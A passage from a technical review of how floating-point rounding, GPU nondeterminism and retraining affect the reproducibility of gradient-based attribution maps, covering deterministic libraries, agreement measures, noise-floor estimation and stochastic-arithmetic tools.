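Small models have more overhead on the A100 because fixed-order sums leave more of the GPU idle. The paper's figures for single products of large matrices are inconsistent, ranging from under 30% to 70%. An attribution map needs the forward pass and only part of the backward pass, so its overhead probably lies between those for inference and training.

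For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to x86 and ARM processors, Apple GPUs and training on many GPUs. The overhead was much larger this time. On eight H100 GPUs, RepOps in BF16 was 12.2 times slower than optimised PyTorch in BF16, processing 23,600 tokens per second compared with 288,000. The gap narrowed to about 8.8 times on 48 GPUs because PyTorch lost more of its speed to communication between machines. The eight-GPU figure is more relevant to computing an attribution map on one machine.

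The two studies probably differ so much because they compared RepOps with different baselines. PyTorch in BF16 can use the fast matrix units of the H100, while RepOps has to control each rounding. OPEN-1B avoids part of this slowdown by doing most of its matrix products with 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the matrix units can add them in any order and get the same bits. With this method, OPEN-1B was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs.

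The same idea helps with the backward pass of attention. Donaghy and colleagues add up the query gradient in 64-bit *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole multiples of one small unit. The program rounds each contribution once, when converting it to fixed point, and after that the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

RepOps can therefore compute most of the gradients needed to explain a language model. Its backward pass already runs through attention and the linear layers down to the token vectors. The 8-bit version is less suitable, because its backward pass ignores the rounding to integers and so doesn't compute the model's exact derivative. Neither study tested convolutional networks, so RepOps may lack operations that an image classifier needs. Gensyn also calls the library proprietary, which limits its availability, but Microsoft's RepDL, which Arun and colleagues credit with the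 approach, is open source.

### Rounding from a higher precision

Two machines can also get matching bits without controlling the order of every sum. Arun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues that computes each operation in FP64 and rounds the result to FP32. The two machines then nearly always round to the same number. When a result lies close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers, the first machine records which way it rounded, and the second rounds the same way. Training GPT-2 with this method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and required 18 MB of recorded decisions per training step. The method fails if the two machines' FP64 results differ by more than it allows for.

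A simpler variant may be enough for attribution maps. Both machines compute the whole map in FP64 and round only the final scores to FP32. Suppose their FP64 scores differ by a relative 10⁻¹³. Neighbouring FP32 numbers differ by a relative 10⁻⁷ or so, so a score would round differently about once in a million cases. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 scores, so about one map in seven would contain a mismatch. Mismatches would be more common for scores close to zero and for ill-conditioned gradients. The method needs no special library, only the time and memory for FP64, but nobody seems to have tested it on real maps.

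### Signs that something has gone wrong

The most obvious sign of a nondeterministic operation is an error message saying that it has no deterministic version. On GPUs, PyTorch lists the backward passes of bilinear interpolation and two-dimensional adaptive average pooling as such operations. Interpolation is a problem in networks that enlarge feature maps internally, as many segmentation models do. Enlarging a finished Grad-CAM map does not cause this problem because no gradient passes through that step.

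Sometimes the operation is unnecessary. The VGG networks in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, contain an adaptive pooling layer that reduces its input to 7 × 7 cells. A 224 × 224 image already gives the layer an input of that size, so the layer changes nothing and the user can remove it. When the operation is necessary, running the model on a CPU avoids most of these errors but is slower.

PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about `index_add` on GPUs. The *Reproducibility* page shows it stopping with an error, while the list of affected operations includes it among those that switch to a deterministic version. Running the operation in the installed version of PyTorch shows which behavior applies.

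An error can also persist because a setting was made too late. In the PyTorch forum thread *Reproducibility not possible despite following PyTorch guidelines*, a user turned on deterministic algorithms in every file and still got an error from cuBLAS. According to the error message, `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` has to be set before the program starts. Setting it at the top of the script, before importing PyTorch, usually works too. A notebook that has already used the GPU has to be restarted for the setting to take effect.

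With `warn_only=True`, PyTorch prints a warning when an operation has no deterministic version, then runs it anyway. Under this setting, three of the four attention implementations use a backward pass whose results can vary between runs, even though two of those three also have a repeatable one. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes this setting for TAO, a toolkit for vision models. TAO forces `MATH` attention, which stays repeatable, but bilinear interpolation can still vary. Anyone who needs bit-identical results should leave `warn_only` off.

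Kernels from outside PyTorch may not even give a warning. According to PyTorch's developer guide, each operation's code has to check the deterministic setting itself, so the setting has no effect on a third-party kernel that doesn't check it.

Upgrading PyTorch can introduce the same problem. Before version 2.14, released in September 2026, PyTorch used `MATH` for attention inputs with three dimensions instead of the usual four. It now uses the faster implementations for these inputs (PyTorch, 2026). As a result, the attention gradient in a script that never turned on deterministic algorithms could have been repeatable before the upgrade but vary between runs after it. Naming the implementation in the code, as in the script above, prevents this.

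If maps match across repeated runs but change with the batch size, the deterministic settings are working as intended. They don't prevent differences between batch sizes, so the remedy is to keep the batch size fixed or use batch-invariant kernels.

When two maps differ for no apparent reason, *Verde* describes a way to find where the difference starts. Each machine records a checksum of every operation's inputs and outputs, in the order the operations run. The difference starts at the first operation whose inputs match but whose outputs don't. Later differences may only result from this one. In PyTorch, hooks on each layer can collect the checksums, and version 2.10 added a tool called `DebugMode` for tracing numerical differences. The records have to include the backward pass, because the forward passes can match bit for bit while the gradients differ.

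## Comparing two explanations and judging whether the difference matters

To judge whether a difference between two attribution maps matters, one needs to know how much the arithmetic alone changes the map (the noise floor) and whether a change of that size would alter the conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a noise floor for gradient-based maps across platforms. The measurements below either concern predictions, activations and processed brain images, or compare explanations that differ for reasons other than rounding.

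### Measures of agreement

Let $a$ and $b$ be two maps with $n$ signed scores each, before any rescaling for display. The *relative L2 difference* divides the length of $b - a$ by the length of the reference map $a$, and cosine similarity compares only the directions:

$$\frac{\lVert b - a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

*Rank correlation* compares the order of the scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$ and there are no ties, Spearman's version is

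$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Top-k overlap* compares only the $k$ highest-ranked inputs from each explanation. If the two sets share $m$ inputs, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses $m/k$, while the *Jaccard overlap* divides $m$ by the number of distinct inputs across both sets, which gives $m/(2k-m)$. *Sign agreement*, also from the 2022 paper, is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that appear in both sets with the same sign.

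*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares images window by window:

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean within a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The usual constants are $c_1 = (0.01R)^2$ and $c_2 = (0.03R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible values. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

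Suppose one machine returns the scores (1.00, 0.501, 0.500, 0.1, 0) and another returns (1.00, 0.500, 0.501, 0.1, 0). The second and third inputs have swapped places:

| Measure | Value | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative L2 difference | 0.00115 | Changes among small scores |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9999993 | Overall scale, and changes among small scores |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.90 | The size of the gaps between scores |
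| Top-two overlap, $m/k$ | 1/2 | How narrowly an input missed the cut-off |
| Top-two overlap, Jaccard | 1/3 | The same |
| Sign agreement, top two | 1/2 | The size of the scores |
| SSIM, one window, $R = 1$ | 0.999998 | Changes in dim areas |

Sign agreement is 1/2 even though no score changed sign, because this version counts an input only if it is in both sets. It would be 1 if computed over all five inputs. The top-three sets are identical, so the overlap at $k = 3$ is also 1.

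Cosine similarity and the L2 difference depend mostly on the largest scores. If a map has one score of 1 and a hundred scores of 0.001, reversing the sign of all hundred gives a relative L2 difference of only 2% and a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale, so doubling every score leaves it at 1 but gives a relative L2 difference of 100%.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because large areas of near-zero background can make two maps look unrelated even when they highlight the same object. For example, if two maps order the top 5% of pixels identically but order the rest at random, the correlation averages only about 0.14.

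Two unrelated maps of $n$ values share, by chance, an average fraction $k/n$ of their top-k sets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two random maps of it share about 31 of their top 307. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared maps from retrained models at four cut-offs between 5% and 25% and found that the overlap depends on the cut-off. It is safer to report the overlap at several cut-offs, or at the one that the conclusion uses.

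SSIM takes position into account but can be insensitive to differences in dim areas. If two windows have the same mean and exactly opposite patterns, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, and $R = 1$, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and SSIM is still 0.996.

### When two features can swap places

Let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be the exact scores of two inputs, with $s_i > s_j$. A machine returns $s_i + e_i$ and $s_j + e_j$, with errors no larger than $E_i$ and $E_j$. The computed scores tie or swap only if

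$$s_i + e_i \le s_j + e_j$$

Moving the errors to one side gives

$$s_i - s_j \le e_j - e_i \le E_i + E_j$$

Two inputs can therefore swap ranks only if the gap between their exact scores is at most the sum of their numerical errors. With a gap of 0.001 and errors of at most 0.0004 each, the order cannot change. With errors of up to 0.0006 each, it may change.

In practice, the exact scores are unknown and only one machine's computed gap is available. The second machine has its own errors, so the computed gap must exceed the sum of the error bounds on both machines to guarantee the same order. If $E$ bounds every error on both machines, the computed gap must exceed $4E$, whereas an exact gap need only exceed $2E$.

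With one such bound, a top-k set can be checked by testing only the gap between the scores at positions $k$ and $k+1$. This gap is often tiny for an image because there are so many pixels. If the 50,176 scores of a 224 × 224 image were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, consecutive scores in the ranking would differ by about 0.00002 on average. With errors of up to 10⁻⁶ per score, the two pixels at the boundary would be close enough to swap in roughly one map in ten. One swap in the top 5% barely matters, because the Jaccard overlap is still 0.9992. But one swap can overturn a conclusion that names the single most important word in a sentence.

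The test assumes the worst case, in which the two errors push the scores in opposite directions. If they push in the same direction, they partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_i - e_j) = \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \mathrm{Var}(e_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared GPU matrix products for single inputs and batches and found correlated errors across the outputs in both BF16 and FP16. Attribution scores may have correlated errors too, so recording the gap between two scores in every run is better than combining their separate error estimates.

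### Estimating the noise floor

The following procedure works for any of the measures above:

1. Write the conclusion as a rule that a program can apply, such as "at least 60% of the positive importance lies inside the dog's outline".
2. Make a reference run in higher precision, with the same weights, input, explained output and random draws.
3. Compute the map several times on each platform. Include fresh processes and all the batch sizes that people are likely to use.
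4. Measure how far each map is from the reference and from the maps on other platforms. The largest difference between platforms is an estimate of the noise floor, and the largest difference from the reference is an estimate of the numerical error.
5. Compare both figures with the claimed effect, in the same units.
6. Apply the rule to every map and count how often the answer changes.

Both comparisons in step 4 are necessary, because platforms can share an error.

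Suppose the reference map puts 64.0% of the importance inside the outline, and the other runs range from 63.7% to 64.2%. The numerical error is at most 0.3 percentage points and the platforms differ by at most 0.5, so the claim of "at least 60%" holds in every run, but a claim that this image scores higher than another at 63.9% could fail in some. If step 6 gives different answers, arithmetic alone can change an audit's verdict, regardless of the similarity scores.

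Repeating the calculation on one machine can make the noise floor look like zero. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) tested this for a language model's BF16 predictions on multiple-choice questions. Repeating a batched run on 11 questions gave identical scores. But on 225 questions, switching from batches of eight to one question at a time moved the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and by up to 1.75, and changed five or six answers in each of two test conditions. Some changes corrected wrong answers and others introduced errors, so the number of correct answers changed by at most three. The study therefore treats differences of up to three questions as noise.

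A noise floor applies only to the number format in which it was measured. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), another study of predictions, the noise in BF16 was 8 times that in FP16, and the noise in FP16 was 8,192 times that in FP32. These ratios match the differences in fraction bits between the formats. About half of the differences in the 16-bit formats were exactly zero because the results rounded to the same number. A median can therefore be close to zero even when some differences are large.

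The number of runs determines how much the largest observed difference can tell. Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic*, give a rule that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. If fewer than a fraction $p$ of all possible runs stay within some limit, the chance that $n$ independent runs all do so is less than $p^n$. Keeping this chance below $\alpha$ requires

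$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln p}$$

If ten runs all stay within the limit, we can say with 80% confidence that at least 85% of all runs would. Raising both figures to 95% takes 59 runs, again all within the limit. The runs have to vary independently, so 59 repetitions on a machine that always returns the same bits provide no more evidence than one.

### A noise floor for each input

Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023), in *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, estimated a separate noise floor for each brain scan. They tested whether updates to fMRIPrep, a program that prepares scans for analysis, changed its results by more than rounding would. For each of eight people, they ran the program 30 times with random rounding in its mathematical functions, then calculated the mean and standard deviation at each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions). After correcting for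 testing about a million voxels at once, they rejected a new version if its value at even one voxel was too many standard deviations from the mean.

The test accepted versions 20.2.0 to 20.2.4 and rejected 20.2.5 and later. The developers then found that version 20.2.5 had changed how the program resampled brain segmentations. The test therefore detected a real change in the method while accepting differences that rounding could explain.

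The noise floor varied between people, and the number of reliable bits often differed by a factor of three from one scan to another. A threshold set on one scan would therefore not have suited the next. The same could be true of attribution maps, especially if some inputs lie closer than others to the points where ReLUs switch on or off.

Applying the method unchanged to attribution maps would be risky. It assumes normally distributed errors, but a ReLU switch makes a score jump between two values. Chatelain and colleagues also had to blur the images, in most cases with a 15 mm filter, although researchers in the field usually use filters below 8 mm. With less blurring, the test could reject an ordinary run of the same version that produced the 30 reference runs. Blurring an attribution map would hide the fine detail that many people want from it. The largest difference per score, or the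 conclusion itself, is a better basis for the test.

Chatelain and colleagues' checks on the test itself are easy to adopt. One is to leave out each run in turn, estimate the noise floor from the others, and see whether the omitted run passes. Another is to run the test on the result for a different input, which should fail.

For methods that use random draws, repeated runs can also measure sampling noise. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) computed ten explanations per input and measured the distance between every pair. If two people can't use the same SmoothGrad noise samples, these distances show how much disagreement to expect from the draws, separately from the arithmetic noise floor.

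### Stochastic arithmetic

*Stochastic arithmetic* rounds at random, so several runs of the same program on one machine can give different results. The digits that stay the same across runs are probably reliable. This can expose an unstable gradient even when ordinary rounding would give the same result on every run.

The one-unit ReLU network from earlier, with numbers rounded to three significant digits, shows how. Its input is

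$$z = 1.00 + 0.004 - 1.00 - 0.001$$

The exact result of the first addition is 1.004, which lies between the representable numbers 1.00 and 1.01. Ordinary rounding always picks 1.00. *Stochastic rounding* picks at random, favoring the closer number, so it gives 1.00 with probability 60% and 1.01 with probability 40%. If it gives 1.00, the final $z$ is −0.001 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). If it gives 1.01, $z$ is 0.009 and the gradient is (2, 0.8, −2). A few runs are therefore enough to show that the map is unreliable.

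For a score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, a common estimate of the number of reliable bits is

$$-\log_2\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

A score that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.00005 has about 13 reliable bits, or four decimal digits. Sohier and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on two equations whose solution is very sensitive to rounding. The exact answer for the first unknown is 2, and ordinary FP64 gave 1.9999999958, which is correct to 28.8 bits. The estimate from ten thousand randomised runs was 28.5 bits.

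Counting reliable digits is not very informative for scores close to zero, because a score that should be exactly zero has no reliable digits even if its error is only 10⁻¹². For such scores, comparing the absolute spread with the largest score in the map is more informative.

Random rounding can also hide a bias in ordinary rounding. For example, the BF16 running total described earlier gets stuck at 256 with ordinary rounding. With stochastic rounding, it moves up to 258 half the time and keeps growing at the right average rate, so the randomised runs would centre on the correct sum while the ordinary program returns a much smaller one. The spread of the randomised runs alone would not reveal this bias, but comparing them with the ordinary result would.

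The spread of explanations measured with large perturbations does not always shrink in proportion as the perturbations get smaller. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that, below a certain noise level, reducing the noise further no longer reduced the spread of gradient-based explanations. Removing the ReLU layers eliminated this plateau. The experiment perturbed the input rather than the arithmetic, but it is a reason to use perturbations about the size of actual rounding errors.

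### Fuzzy PyTorch

Early tests of stochastic arithmetic on neural networks were extremely slow. Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2023), in *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis*, used Verrou, a tool that intercepts a program's arithmetic while it runs. FastSurfer, a network that labels brain regions, normally took 30 minutes per scan but needed 16 to 17 days under Verrou, so the team completed only four randomised runs. SynthMorph, which aligns brain scans, kept about 19 of 24 bits of precision, compared with 13 for a traditional program.

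Gonzalez Pepe, Chatelain and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical stability of DeepGOPlus inference*, ran a protein-function classifier ten times. On average, about four of the 7.2 available digits in its class probabilities were reliable, but its accuracy measures hardly changed. Both studies examined only predictions.

*Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a much faster tool, a version of PyTorch that replaces ordinary arithmetic with randomised arithmetic. It has two rounding modes. Stochastic rounding works as in the example above and leaves exact results unchanged. *Up-down rounding* first rounds normally and then moves the result one representable step up or down with equal probability, even if the result was exact. It generally adds more noise than stochastic rounding.

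The modes also give different averages. When Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues summed $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ in FP32, the average with stochastic rounding was close to the FP64 sum, while up-down rounding centred on the ordinary FP32 result. Up-down runs therefore describe the noise around the program's actual result, with any bias that result contains.

On three networks, Fuzzy PyTorch was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou:

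| Network | Stochastic rounding | Up-down rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small digit classifier | 31 times | 39 times |
| FastSurfer | 49 times | 60 times |
| WavLM speech classifier | 8 times | 6 times |

The tested models had 1 million to 341 million parameters, far fewer than today's large language models. Each analysis still needs about ten or more runs.

Fuzzy PyTorch leaves out some operations that matter for explanations. It doesn't randomise the exponential and logarithm, because doing so caused large errors, especially for inputs near zero. Softmax and attention both use exponentials, so Fuzzy PyTorch simulates only part of their rounding error. It also excludes `argmax`, which finds the position of the largest value, because up-down rounding can change the result when two values are close. It runs only on CPUs, so it can imitate the size of GPU rounding errors but can't reproduce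 the behaviour of a particular GPU's atomic additions or matrix units.

In the WavLM tests, the accuracy measures were reliable to about six digits, but the class probabilities only to about four. *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging* (2026) found that a large fraction of FastSurfer's activations had no reliable digits, although the final segmentations were accurate. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues traced this to max-pooling layers that selected different positions in the scan's background from run to run. The backward pass uses the positions selected in the forward pass, so an attribution map could be less stable than the segmentation.

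Nobody seems to have applied Fuzzy PyTorch to attribution maps yet, and its own tests covered outputs and activations. However, *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) used it to train FastSurfer, which requires a backward pass, so computing input gradients with it should be possible. For models too large for this, the noise test that Lee used on Gemma-4 is a substitute that needs less compute, because it perturbs whole layer outputs rather than every operation.

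### Prediction margins in medical models

The ranking test also applies to the classes a model chooses between. Rounding can change the prediction only if the *margin*, the gap between the two leading scores, is no larger than the sum of their errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined this condition in medical models in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2027; first appeared September 2026). They kept the weights, inputs and decision rule fixed and compared a single-GPU set-up with software that splits the model across several GPUs.

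One language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B, gave different outputs on about 25% of unmodified US medical exam questions, 26% of unmodified Chinese exam questions and 46% of unmodified questions from a medical website. The study doesn't report how often outputs differ between repeated runs on the single-GPU set-up, so there is no baseline for comparison. The figures may also be unusually high. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), switching between two attention implementations in BF16 changed the most probable next token on 8% of prompts.

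Wang and colleagues also tested models that process images, searching for small changes to each image that would leave the single-GPU answer correct but make the multi-GPU answer wrong. The search succeeded 21% to 98% of the time, but these rates don't measure how often the answers disagree in ordinary use. Running the most sensitive layers in higher precision reduced the average success rate from 56% to 21%, which suggests that numerical differences caused much of the disagreement.

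All of this evidence is about predictions. A map can be stable even when the margin is narrow, because the gradient of one class's logit doesn't depend on which class the model predicts, and it can be unstable when the margin is wide. The margin does matter if a program computes the map for whichever class the model predicts, because two machines may then produce maps for different classes. Choosing the class in advance prevents this.

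## When the model has been retrained

A noise floor measured with fixed weights no longer applies after the model is retrained. Rounding differences can grow during training, so two runs with the same data and seed can produce different networks. Researchers have measured how much rounding alone changes the predictions of retrained models, but those who compared attribution maps also changed the seed, the data or its order, so their results don't isolate the effect of rounding.

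### How a rounding difference grows

Each training step moves the weights $w$ a short distance against the gradient of the loss $L_t$ on the current batch, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_t(w_t)$$

Suppose two runs see the same batches but their weights differ by $d_t$, and rounding makes their gradients differ by a further $r_t$. To first order,

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,d_t - \eta\,r_t$$

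where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the existing difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks if $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$, and grows if $\lambda$ is negative or larger than $2/\eta$. With a factor of 1.1 per step, a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 after about 190 steps.

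Real runs can diverge about that quickly. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with everything but the arithmetic held constant, weights diverged within 100 steps on a GPU but were still identical after 10,000 steps on a CPU.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest possible amount, a single bit (about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰). The accuracies of the two runs differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After 500 passes, both accuracies were close to 90%, but the two runs had produced different classifiers.

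To compare this with other sources of variation, they trained 100 models for each source and held the rest fixed:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
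| All sources except the single bit | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Rounding alone therefore changed the predictions about as much as new initial weights did. Keeping the runs identical for the first 50 passes barely reduced the differences. The effect was weaker on easy handwritten digits, where models that started one bit apart disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied. In linear models, whose loss has no negative curvature, the changed bit altered no test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

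Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found much the same on ImageNet. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 14.68% of test images when only the arithmetic varied and on 14.89% when only the seed did. Accuracy was 76.6% in both cases. They also put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into one batch on a TPU and changed only their order. The order would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but the trained models still gave different predictions.

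*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) reports that the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was about 74% of its value with different seeds. The result is less striking in terms of variance, where the ratio is about 55%.

Deterministic settings prevent the divergence when training runs use the same type of GPU. For runs on different types, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the trained models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

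### Fine-tuned language models

More recent work has not overturned the one-bit result, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, still cites it. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) looked at variation inside a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B for 29 steps with LoRA and recorded which internal features tended to be active together.

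The distance between two models is 0 if they share all of their 10,000 strongest links between features and 1 if they share none. Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while each was 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model. Variation between runs could therefore account for more than half of the apparent effect of fine-tuning. The seed changed both the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data, so rounding alone does not explain the difference between runs.

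Analysing a model with the same weights on another type of GPU changed the links about as much as a new seed did. Chen and colleagues at first mixed GPU types, and models seemed to stand out more clearly from their reruns the longer they were trained with DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers). None of the 4 runs stood out after 12 steps, 2 did after 29, and all 4 did after 60. On a single GPU type the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. These are measurements of activations, but maps of retrained models could mislead in the same way if they come from different machines.

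### Noise in the maps of retrained classifiers

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each of three image networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101. Each copy started from different random weights and saw its batches in a different random order, so the experiment measured the effect of these two differences. Rounding contributed little, if anything.

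For each image, they computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

$$r = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the part that changes from copy to copy is larger than the part they share. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the cosine similarity between two copies' maps, $r^2/(1+r^2)$. The last column below applies this formula to the results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

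| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Estimated similarity, ResNet18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
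| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image, and SHAP estimates the average contribution of each part of the image across many combinations of parts. Unrelated maps would still score about 0.18, because 30 random maps don't average exactly to zero.

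Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and on the smaller CIFAR-10 images even its last-layer version reached just 0.816 with VGG19. The differences between the other methods are less certain because Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for LIME and SmoothGrad and a tenth of the validation set for integrated gradients.

In another test, all copies of ResNet18 started with the same weights, but the batches varied. The ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830, so fixing the initialisation removes a small part of the variation. In experiments with small networks, noise increased with depth and decreased with width. Adding ReLU or max-pooling made the maps much noisier.

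### Equal predictions, different gradients

Accuracy doesn't show which retrained model has the better map. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* finds that accuracy differs between repeated runs on a particular test set, but hardly at all on the wider population the test images came from. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022) reports that the amount of spurious importance in a map varies from model to model, even among models that generalise well.

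In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input but have completely different gradients. They start with any bounded, suitably regular function that has the desired gradients. In each region where the original classifier gives one label, they add a constant that makes the function's sign match that label. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so only a thin strip at the boundary between regions needs separate treatment.

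Suppose two models take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and answer "yes" when their score is positive. The first model's score is $x$. The second's is $2 - x$ for positive inputs and $-2 - x$ for negative ones, with a steep line joining the two pieces around zero. The models give the same labels, but away from zero the first has gradient 1 and the second has gradient −1. The theorem requires only the labels to match, not the scores.

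Black and colleagues then measured the differences that occur in ordinary training. They used hundreds of models for each of seven datasets and compared the five inputs with the highest gradient scores. The table shows the average fraction that two maps share:

| Dataset | Two inputs, same model | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
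| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Colon tissue | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On the seizure data, training with a new seed changed the top five about as much as explaining a different recording. Removing one training example usually had less effect than changing the seed. Predictions followed the same pattern on six of the seven datasets. On German Credit, at least two of the models disagreed on 57% of test inputs when the seed changed, but on only 26% when one example was removed. These results are hard to reconcile with Summers and Dinneen's finding that every source has nearly the same effect. One possible reason for the difference is that five of the datasets are tables of numbers, where training may be more stable, though Fashion-MNIST,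 a set of images, shows the gap too.

### What smoothing gains and loses

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, asked whether SmoothGrad makes maps depend less on the particular training data. They prove an upper limit on how much a map can change when one training example changes. For SmoothGrad with noise level $\sigma$, that limit is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$$

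where $\beta$ describes how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change and $c$ sets the learning rate. More noise lowers the limit. The limit on the distance between the smoothed and original maps grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and this distance is what Ye and Farnia call the loss of fidelity.

They tested the idea with two ResNet50 networks, each trained on 500,000 ImageNet photographs that the other had not seen. The noise was 15% of the range of pixel values, with 100 samples per map. They compared the maps by SSIM and by the Jaccard overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels:

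| Method | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 overlap | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

For plain gradients, smoothing raised the number of shared top pixels from roughly 57 to 109 out of 500, so most still differ. Grad-CAM maps are very similar by SSIM because they consist of a few large blobs, but their brightest pixels rarely coincide.

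In Woerl and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad raised the ratio on CIFAR-10 but did not help on Imagenette, where it left the ratio for integrated gradients unchanged or lowered it. The benefit seems to depend on the dataset and the noise level, so it needs checking for each model.

An explanation with lower fidelity also isn't necessarily worse. The unsmoothed gradient describes the model's response to very small input changes, while signed SmoothGrad describes its average slope over a wider neighbourhood. A developer who wants to know how larger changes affect the score may prefer the smoothed map.

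### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but it requires $n$ training runs. Woerl and colleagues give a 5.5-fold gain for 30 networks and a 7-fold gain for 50. For ResNet18's input gradients, averaging over 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2, and two such averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91.

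For plain signed gradients, the average has an exact meaning:

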